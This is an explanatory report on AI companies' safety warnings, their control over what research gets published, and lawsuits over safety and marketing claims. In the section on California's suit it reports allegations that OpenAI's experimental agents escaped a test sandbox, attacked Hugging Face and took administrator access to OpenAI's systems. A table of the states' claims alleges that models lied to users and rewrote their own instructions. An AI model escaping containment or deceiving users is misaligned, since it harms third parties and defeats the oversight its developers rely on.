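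The December results concern another company's models, so they can't show that Anthropic described Mythos Preview correctly. They do support its forecast that such skills would spread and improve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no AI model to sell, now gives a similar warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Neither body has shown that a catastrophe is likely. WVU's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* (2026) summarizes the middle position that the researcher Mohammad Ahmad took in the spring, that Mythos was a real threat but did not change the basic rules of cybersecurity. AISI's advice in April was indeed quite ordinary: install updates, control access and keep good logs.

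### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward self-improving AI, and that the fears were not a "marketing stunt". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

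Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A communications department would probably not have drafted this reply. An AI-generated summary above *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes a similar admission to Anthropic itself. If the summary was based on Hubinger's reply, it presented one employee's opinion as a company statement.

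Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on September 12, and OpenAI called for international technical standards on September 21, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies said that powerful models need regulation and independent tests before release. Roger Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between rivals, but noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to go faster.

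ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, examined what the companies had to gain. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to win over investors. In a part of the analysis published by Hürriyet Daily News as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), he said the largest companies were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason".

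The moat argument is plausible because a rule that requires expensive tests costs a small company a larger share of its income. Mills counts Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller AI company, among the critics, though Gomez has a commercial interest too. The argument would be stronger if critics identified a particular rule that burdened small companies without making anyone safer. A law that applied only to the most expensive models would instead burden the companies now asking for it.

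President Trump dismissed the risk to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China, and the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a different objection, that the warnings drew attention away from harm that AI already causes. This objection does not depend on the warnings being false or insincere. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," Shoker said, while AI systems in military use "are already used to kill people". The Associated Press listed surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental impact of data centers among the subjects that companies would find less comfortable.

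Shoker is right that military AI deserves attention, as the strike on the school in Minab shows. The claim about displacement is harder to assess, since nobody has shown that the September warnings reduced press coverage of military AI or surveillance. People who worry about one danger of AI may also become more interested in the others. The objection fits the September warnings better than the April one, which concerned hacking. Amodei had also raised concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance with the Pentagon, so Anthropic has not avoided those subjects entirely.

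### Did the warnings change public opinion?

Amodei has denied that chief executives' warnings made AI unpopular. He thinks the reason is that the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Gioino (2026) disagrees in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds people of crashes, and by the 1930s they avoided even pictures of mountains and night flights.

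The comparison is imperfect because public authorities investigated airline crashes, which allowed airlines to say little about danger themselves. An AI company that said as little today would leave its customers with fewer independent sources of information than air passengers have.

The surveys don't settle the dispute. Pew's measure of public concern about AI barely moved between 2023 and June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, so if the announcement frightened people, it didn't frighten them enough to change this figure. Walker cites an NBC poll in which 57 percent said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but NBC conducted it in March, before the announcement. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before, but another year of news about jobs and cheating, and of using chatbots themselves,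 could also explain the rise.

Older warnings may have had more effect. The earlier jump in Pew's figure roughly coincided with a 2023 letter in which hundreds of researchers and executives compared the risk from AI to nuclear war. But millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, so the timing fits either explanation. To distinguish the effect of warnings from that of using the product, researchers could randomly assign people to see a company's warning, an ordinary product announcement or neither, then ask how capable and how dangerous they think the product is. The experiment would also test the skeptics' assumption that fear makes a product seem more powerful.

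There is better evidence that the warnings affected people in power. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development, though he already wanted stricter rules.

### Why a warning can be self-serving and true

A company's motive affects how much a listener can learn from its warning, but it doesn't change what the model can do. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. A careful company would warn about 16 of those and, by mistake, about 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so a model it warns about has a 67 percent chance (16 in 24) of being dangerous. A company that profits from fear might warn about the same 16 dangerous models and 48 of the harmless ones, which lowers the chance to 25 percent (16 in 64). That is barely above the 20 percent a listener would have assumed without any warning.

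It therefore helps to ask whether a company would have said the same thing about a harmless model. A precise claim is one sign that it would not have, because outsiders can check it. They would have disproved Anthropic's claim about a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD within days if the flaw had not existed. They have no such way to test Coxon's prediction of systems that "can hack anything", however sincere it was. Precision is not enough by itself, as ShotSpotter's 97 percent figure shows.

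Outside checks are stronger evidence, and the two sets of warnings differ most in whether outsiders can check them. AISI and Epoch could test what Mythos Preview did to software. The September warnings were mainly about future systems, which nobody can test yet. The closest check is METR's October review, which tentatively judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's current models to be low. That finding is compatible with a warning about later models but does not confirm it.

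A warning is also more believable when the speaker gives something up by making it. Anthropic gave up some sales for about two months by withholding Mythos Preview. The $100 million in credits probably cost it much less than that, because prices normally include a profit. OpenAI's pause in training could be a larger sacrifice, depending on how long it lasts. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, so it could warn of danger with less chance of having to stop work. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most sought-after employers, although a researcher with shares in the company might still profit from its success.

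Timing is the weakest of these signs because AI companies nearly always have a product, a funding round or proposed legislation to think about. A warning shortly before a share sale still deserves suspicion, but the companies' statements over several years are more informative. After Anthropic and OpenAI have sold their shares, a frightening statement could lower the share price, and it will be easier to tell which warnings they are willing to repeat.

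## OpenAI's economic research and who decides what is published

Former OpenAI employees have complained that the company holds back research on the harm AI may do to the economy, nearly the opposite of the complaint from Anthropic's critics, who say it publicized a danger because fear sells. OpenAI's economists work under the head of global affairs, the department that deals with governments and public policy, so some non-technical staff have a say in what researchers study and publish. How they have used that influence is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

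### How the economists joined global affairs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, told Fortune that August about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. His remark is more credible because he spoke under his own name and had been prepared to lose his OpenAI shares for the freedom to criticize the company. But the remark was general, and he had left several months before he made it.

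That October, Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on OpenAI's readiness for such AI, also left. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding the team and reassigning its economic researchers. They moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment the same week under the heading "Global Affairs". In a farewell post, Brundage accepted that a company needs some limits on what its researchers publish and said he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him.

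There is a sensible case for the move. People who advise governments on jobs need good economics, and economists who work near them will hear which questions matter. But a public affairs department also has to win governments over, and a study that predicts large job losses can make that harder.

### What WIRED reported

In December 2025, WIRED cited four unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic downsides. At least two members of the economic research team had left over the issue. One was Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. WIRED also reported that the team's reporting line led to Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative who runs global affairs at OpenAI.

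Other outlets gave different accounts of Cunningham's internal farewell message, the best-known part of the story. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", which is a warning about where the team was heading. According to Gizmodo, Cunningham wrote that the team was already "pretty much" functioning as one, which is a judgment on work it had already published.

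Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in a staff memo that WIRED quoted. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it put AI into the world, so people expected it to build solutions as well as publish on problems. He did not tell researchers to avoid hard subjects. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

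### The projects that Sun's sources listed

Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay that the New York Times first published under another title, gave more detail about the research itself. Multiple unnamed sources told Jasmine Sun that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" studies of five subjects:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
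- the gap between cities and the countryside
- ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions
- the economy in the long run

An employee who had worked with Lehane said that when papers covered AI's downsides, Lehane would refuse to "release something about a problem until we have a solution". Lehane said on the record that he wanted economists to inform policy and not do "niche" academic work: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

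Lehane's explanation fits some of these projects better than others. Long-run forecasts about a technology this new are speculative, and a manager could reasonably prefer other work. But a count of ChatGPT users in cities and in the countryside is clearly applied research, and a government deciding where to pay for training would want to see it.

A rule that solutions must come first also has a good precedent in security research, where researchers keep software flaws from attackers until the flaws are fixed. But publishing the fact that few of a town's residents use ChatGPT doesn't help anyone attack the town. Many of the solutions would have to come from schools, legislators or unions, who can't start work on a problem they haven't heard of.

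It matters whether OpenAI dropped these projects before they had results or withheld results it already had. Every research team turns down more ideas than it pursues, so dropping projects early would be suspicious mainly if flattering projects of similar quality went ahead. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, writes that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the studies and reads Sun's essay as suggesting that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and then withheld them. Sun's wording is weaker on both points. Her sources described projects that "could produce" unflattering results, so OpenAI may never have had any results to withhold.

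### What is documented

| Claim about OpenAI | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Economists work within global affairs | Lehane's on-record account of their purpose, and the heading on Chatterji's appointment |
| Leaders want the company to offer solutions along with problems | Kwon's memo |
| Cunningham feared the team was becoming an advocacy arm | His internal message, as sources described it to WIRED |
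| The company grew reluctant to publish bad news | Four unnamed sources, whom the spokesperson's account contradicts |
| Lehane refused to release findings without a solution | One unnamed employee |
| Lehane's team set aside five lines of research | Multiple unnamed sources |
| OpenAI blocked a particular finished paper | None has come to light |

The unnamed sources deserve some weight. Sun interviewed more than 50 people over two and a half months, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*. Her account of Lehane's rule also resembles Kwon's memo, though Kwon put it more mildly. But WIRED's four sources and Sun's may include the same people, so the two articles can't be treated as fully independent.

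Employees also have reasons to stay anonymous. Sun noticed that people in the industry were more worried about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists" when she began recording. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (October 2026) reported that three former employees accused OpenAI of firing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Either way, the dispute probably made colleagues who watched it less willing to talk.

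### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has published research on job losses, which suggests that it is not determined to hide bad news. Its April 2026 report, *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, covers 921 occupations and about 148 million US jobs. OpenAI assessed each occupation on whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether the work still needs a person at its center, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed. It rated about 18 percent of the jobs, or roughly 27 million, as being at higher risk of automation in the near term.

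The report also replaces a more alarming measure. In a 2023 paper, OpenAI researchers and colleagues estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers. OpenAI now calls such measures of exposure "too blunt" to identify where AI may affect jobs first. The criticism is fair, since AI's ability to do a nurse's paperwork doesn't mean the nurse is about to lose the job. Replacing the measure is also convenient for the company, and an outsider can't tell from the report which reason came first.

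Later publications lean toward good news, though not uniformly. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual jobs. The summary of *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, mentions "larger budgets" for AI-related projects and "shifting demand" for freelance services. It doesn't give the direction of the shift in demand, which freelancers worried about their work would want to know.

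OpenAI filed the April and September reports and *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* under "Global Affairs" on its website. That heading fits Lehane's description of economics as a tool for policy, though it doesn't show who approved the wording of the reports. In October, OpenAI published *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) under "Research", with downloadable data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. The data does more to counter selective publication than another report would, because outsiders can look for patterns that OpenAI didn't write up, although they still depend on the company's choice of categories.

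The record on gender is also more mixed than Sun's list suggests. A September 2025 paper on ChatGPT's users, whose authors included Chatterji and Cunningham, reported that the share of users with typically male names had fallen from about 80 percent to slightly under half. OpenAI therefore published on the gender gap at least once, after the gap had closed.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of users who let Claude make personal decisions and later regretted it. Sun thought Anthropic's researchers seemed less afraid than OpenAI's to report bad results. Saunders says this candor is part of Anthropic's brand. The company may therefore lose less than OpenAI would by publishing bad news, but that doesn't make its studies less useful.

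### The Economic Research Exchange

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to study its usage data and promised "credible, independent evidence" on the effects of AI. Each project gets $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant. The request for proposals lists topics including worker displacement, market concentration and who is not benefiting from AI. It also asks how AI changes students' career preparation, which is close to one of the projects that Sun's sources said Lehane's team had set aside. The list omits long-run forecasting and the environment, although OpenAI says it is not exhaustive.

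The researchers "retain independence in study design and analysis", but they must share interim findings and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for working with a company's private data. "Context" could mean a needed caveat about who uses ChatGPT, or a paragraph about the benefits of AI in a paper on layoffs. OpenAI doesn't identify the reviewers in the request, set them a deadline or explain what happens if they and the researcher disagree.

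The request also requires only one written output per project, which may be an internal memo. METR won the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its findings, but the request contains no similar promise. The final contracts may be better, since the request describes its terms as preliminary.

The choice of researchers is reassuring. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first group, led mostly by established academics. One of them is Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, whose earlier work in Denmark found that chatbots had barely changed workers' pay or hours. Academics with secure posts can more easily refuse to put their names to a distorted paper than an employee can. They may still avoid a dispute with the company if they hope to use its data again.

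### Google's "positive tone"

The clearest documents on the role of communications staff in research come from Google. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. An internal page that Reuters read listed reputational problems as a reason, along with ethical, regulatory and legal ones.

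In one case, a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they need not hide the real challenges. A draft had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarization. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and diverse content. The researchers also removed all references to Google's products.

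Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards and was then at Google, told Reuters that blocking research for reasons unrelated to its quality would amount to censorship. Google promised its researchers clearer procedures in early 2021. The rules have changed since then, but this is still the only one of these cases in which documents show public relations staff taking part in the review.

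### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, reportedly tightened its publication rules because of competition. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), summarizing an April 2025 Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review in which authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the lab now releasing the "transformer" papers, the 2017 Google research on which today's chatbots depend.

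Protecting trade secrets explains the six-month embargo well, since a company that pays for a discovery may want to use it before its rivals do, and the delay has a definite limit. But according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the lab had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others. Trade secrets don't explain that, because a poor test score contains nothing for a rival to copy. The lab reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so it may have wanted to avoid public quarrels as much as to hide its own faults.

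DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing, and it continued to release hundreds of papers a year. None of the accounts identifies the reviewers as communications or public affairs staff. They could all have been scientists asked to consider commercial interests, so the DeepMind case is weaker evidence than the Google and OpenAI cases that non-technical staff influence research.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, down from 12 in 2023. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. This is thin evidence that the rules caused the decline, because rivals were also offering huge salaries and shares, and former staff complained more generally that a research lab had become a product team.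 If the rules did drive people out, the lab lost the staff most likely to object to them.

### How an outsider could tell

Companies have good reasons to review research before publishing it, but most of those reasons justify only limited changes. A reviewer who finds an error can point to the faulty number. Protecting privacy usually means reporting on larger groups or giving fewer details. A security flaw justifies delaying publication until someone fixes it, and a trade secret justifies leaving out the method while reporting the result. These reasons are less convincing when a company removes a whole finding or changes only its tone.

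A single paper seldom shows whether a company's review is biased, because the company can nearly always find a real flaw in a study it dislikes. A pattern across many studies is stronger evidence. Suppose a team completes 20 equally careful studies, half with good news about AI and half with bad. Reviewers who looked only for errors should approve similar shares of each. If they release nine of the favorable studies and three of the unfavorable ones, 75 percent of the published studies are favorable, compared with 50 percent of those completed, although every published paper may be accurate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

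Outsiders can't do this calculation today because they see the 12 published studies and not the other eight. As Saunders points out, medicine had the same problem with drug trials that companies ran and never reported. The remedy was a public register in which researchers enter a trial before they know its result. An AI company could register its economic studies in the same way and give a short reason for each one it later stops. A register would still miss ideas that a manager rejects in conversation, which may be how most of the influence happens.

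The Exchange unintentionally comes close to being such a register. OpenAI announced the 14 projects in August 2026, when most had presumably produced no results, and expects them to take between two months and a year. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to count how many led to a public paper and ask the other researchers what happened to their projects.

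## Lawsuits and investigations over safety and accuracy claims

US law mostly lets companies withhold research, as former OpenAI employees say OpenAI did, but it doesn't let them mislead customers. Unlike reporters and researchers, federal and state officials can demand a company's internal records, so their cases may eventually show who wrote a claim and what that person knew. So far, the cases against AI companies have produced a few settlements and many unproven allegations.

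### What makes a claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. It treats a claim as deceptive if three things are true:

- A statement or an omission is likely to mislead people.
- The people it would mislead are acting reasonably. If a company aims an ad at a particular group, such as teenagers or fire chiefs, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.
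- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it.

The company selling the imaginary wildfire camera promised on its web page that the camera "detects 94% of wildfires", with the word "daytime" in a footnote. A fire chief could reasonably assume that the figure includes fires at night, and might not buy the camera if they knew it didn't. The footnote probably wouldn't protect the company from a deception claim, because a qualification has to be prominent enough for people to notice. It also wouldn't help that everyone in the marketing department believed the sentence, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to deceive.

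Companies must also have enough evidence to form a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it, a duty known as substantiation. How much they need depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. The camera company's slogan "Day or night, no fire goes unseen" would fail this requirement because nobody had tested the camera at night, even if it later turned out to work well in the dark.

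Companies are mostly not liable for vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because it can't be tested. No test could prove or disprove, for example, that a camera is "a friend to the forest". This gives cautious copywriters a reason to replace precise claims with vague praise.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through scanners to stadiums, hospitals and schools. Evolv said its Express scanner used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. It also advertised the scanner as more accurate than metal detectors, ten times as fast, and able to cut labor costs by 70 percent.

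Evolv had promised that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items, and the FTC alleged that it had deceived customers about this. Scanners in schools had missed weapons and stopped students for carrying laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it. After the school switched to a more sensitive setting, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. Any detector can catch more weapons if its owner accepts more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

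The settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can detect, how often they raise false alarms and what tests have shown. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts, usually multi-year ones, signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. The company said the case was about past marketing and not about whether its technology worked. That is partly fair, because a scanner can be useful without living up to its advertisements, but a school that relied on those advertisements still got a worse product than it paid for.

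Reporters had already found a problem with a test report that supported Evolv's claims. In 2021 NCS4, a center for sports security at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner and produced a public report and a confidential one. According to the BBC, the confidential version recorded that the scanner had missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs, but the public version omitted this result. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, reported that Evolv had helped edit the public version. Evolv defended the secrecy by saying that details of a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers.

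With only 24 attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent. Even a rate of 25 percent would matter to a school principal worried about knives. Evolv's security argument is a reasonable one for hiding which knives got through and how people carried them, but a weaker one for not telling buyers that the scanner often missed large knives. Evolv could have told buyers this in confidence.

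### What eight states say OpenAI told the public

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, share the same counsel and use large identical passages. The eight complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but one of the eight states' attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

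*Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) quotes the Arizona complaint at length, and *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) describes several of the others. The table lists the main safety statements next to allegations from the same group of suits. The states have not yet proved any of these allegations.

| What the states say OpenAI told the public | What they say was true |
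|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "safe by default" and suitable from age 13 | It coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves |
| It has age-appropriate protections | It encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents |
| It limits "risky or unsafe requests" | It helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings |
| It can give reliable medical advice | It gave dangerous medical advice |
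| OpenAI is "a responsible actor" and tests its models adequately | Its models hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions |

Some of these statements would be easier to challenge than others. An age rating is a definite claim that affects whether parents allow the app, so it is plainly material. "A responsible actor" is close to puffery, and so is the sentence Florida attacked in June, when it became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with an image of OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." The page described ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the sentence is true, because a company can have safety in mind and still build something dangerous. Florida would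 answer that parents take it to mean the product is safe, and how people understand a claim matters under the FTC's test.

Harmful conversations alone also don't prove that a safety claim was deceptive. ChatGPT has so many users that even a well-protected version would sometimes fail badly. As with Anduril's drone crashes, a list of failures is hard to judge without the number of attempts. But in OpenAI's case, a court can order the company to hand over its figures on how often the safeguards failed, and any messages in which staff discussed those figures before approving the words "safe by default".

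The suits also cover capability claims. Arizona objects to statements that ChatGPT could manage personal finances, file tax returns and handle complex tasks like "a team of PhD-level experts without the need for human oversight". The duty of substantiation may help the states most on these claims, because OpenAI would have to show what tests it had when it made them. Some of the evidence is already public in system cards, such as GPT-5's error rate on short factual questions without web access. Those questions were deliberately hard, but someone using ChatGPT to prepare a tax return would still have wanted to know that its answers needed checking.

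### OpenAI's reply to the states

OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026 with stronger safeguards. It also wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The new version gives OpenAI a partial defense because, as the Associated Press noted, all of the states' allegations may date from before its launch. That would weaken the case for a court order changing how ChatGPT works now, but later improvements don't make a claim that misled parents in 2025 accurate. It is also unclear how much the product has improved. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

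According to OpenAI figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Both figures may be right, but they describe typical users, and the states are mostly worried about unusual ones. If 95 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and five spend 100 minutes, the average is 14.5 minutes. The share of teenagers who use it for several hours a day would be more useful. OpenAI also needs evidence for the term "industry-leading", which is a claim about how well it prevents harm.

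### Later suits by Texas, California and four nonprofits

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state alleges ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, allegations much like those of the eight states.

California's suit, filed on November 16, is different because it mostly concerns models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts the attack with OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes". California alleges that:

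- the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company
- OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped
- agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access
- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The last item is the strongest because it is supposed to be OpenAI's own admission, though "lost control" could cover anything from a blocked web request to a break-in. OpenAI has said it found nothing else comparable to the July incident. California says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents, so outsiders can't tell how serious the other 80 or so were.

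*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it took such behavior seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for suing them too, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which is about whether OpenAI told the public it had the problem under control.

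California may still struggle to apply consumer law to these assurances. A parent choosing a chatbot relies on its age rating, but few customers would choose one for how the company isolates its experiments. The people most at risk, such as Hugging Face and its users, weren't necessarily OpenAI's customers. That may be why California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim about danger to the community that doesn't require anyone to have believed an advertisement. Barmann reports that the state wants damages, which compensate victims, but in the complaint's title the state instead requests civil penalties, which punish the company.

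Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute as the state's suit. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs suing under that law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge.

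These lawsuits and investigations have not yet publicly identified any marketing or communications staff. Florida and Texas named Altman as a defendant. California named only the two OpenAI organizations and "Does 1-100", a routine placeholder that allows it to add other defendants later.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*).

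Two weeks later, on the same day that the eight states sued, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Citing one unnamed person, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to the same person, the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. An investigation is not an accusation, and the FTC may close it without filing a case.

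The request for marketing materials makes sense under the FTC's test, because the agency has to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. For example, an incident report from March and an advertisement approved in April would show that the company had the information in time, but not that the person who wrote the advertisement had seen the report. Investigators would need drafts, comments and approval records to establish that. If the FTC gets them and a case follows, some of those records may become public, and they would be the first documented evidence of how a frontier lab's staff write safety claims for customers.

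### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

Since January 2026, a California law passed in 2025, SB 53, has barred developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety plans.

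The ban applies to any statement, whether in a system card, an advertisement, a press interview or a post by the chief executive. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers falls outside the ban, though ordinary consumer law covers it. The ban also wouldn't have covered Evolv's advertisements, ShotSpotter's 97 percent claim or the name "Autopilot".

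An exception protects statements only if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a communications manager asks the head of security whether any agent has ever escaped from testing, hears that none has, and puts this in a press release. If the security team finds an escape a month later, the exception should apply. If the manager never asked, the statement may have been sincere but was hardly reasonable. The case is harder if the manager asked and a security engineer concealed the escape, because the law binds the company and its text doesn't specify whether the manager's good faith or the engineer's knowledge counts.

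Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to the larger developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity and the release of internal documents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety plans and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A first violation in New York can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million.

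### Whether marketing staff can safely report a false claim

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition clearly excludes most people in marketing, sales, design and communications. A technical writer who edits system cards or a press officer who drafts incident notices might argue that their job involves addressing risk, but they would find out whether a court agreed only after losing the job and suing.

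Older laws fill much of this gap.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected violation of federal, state or local law |
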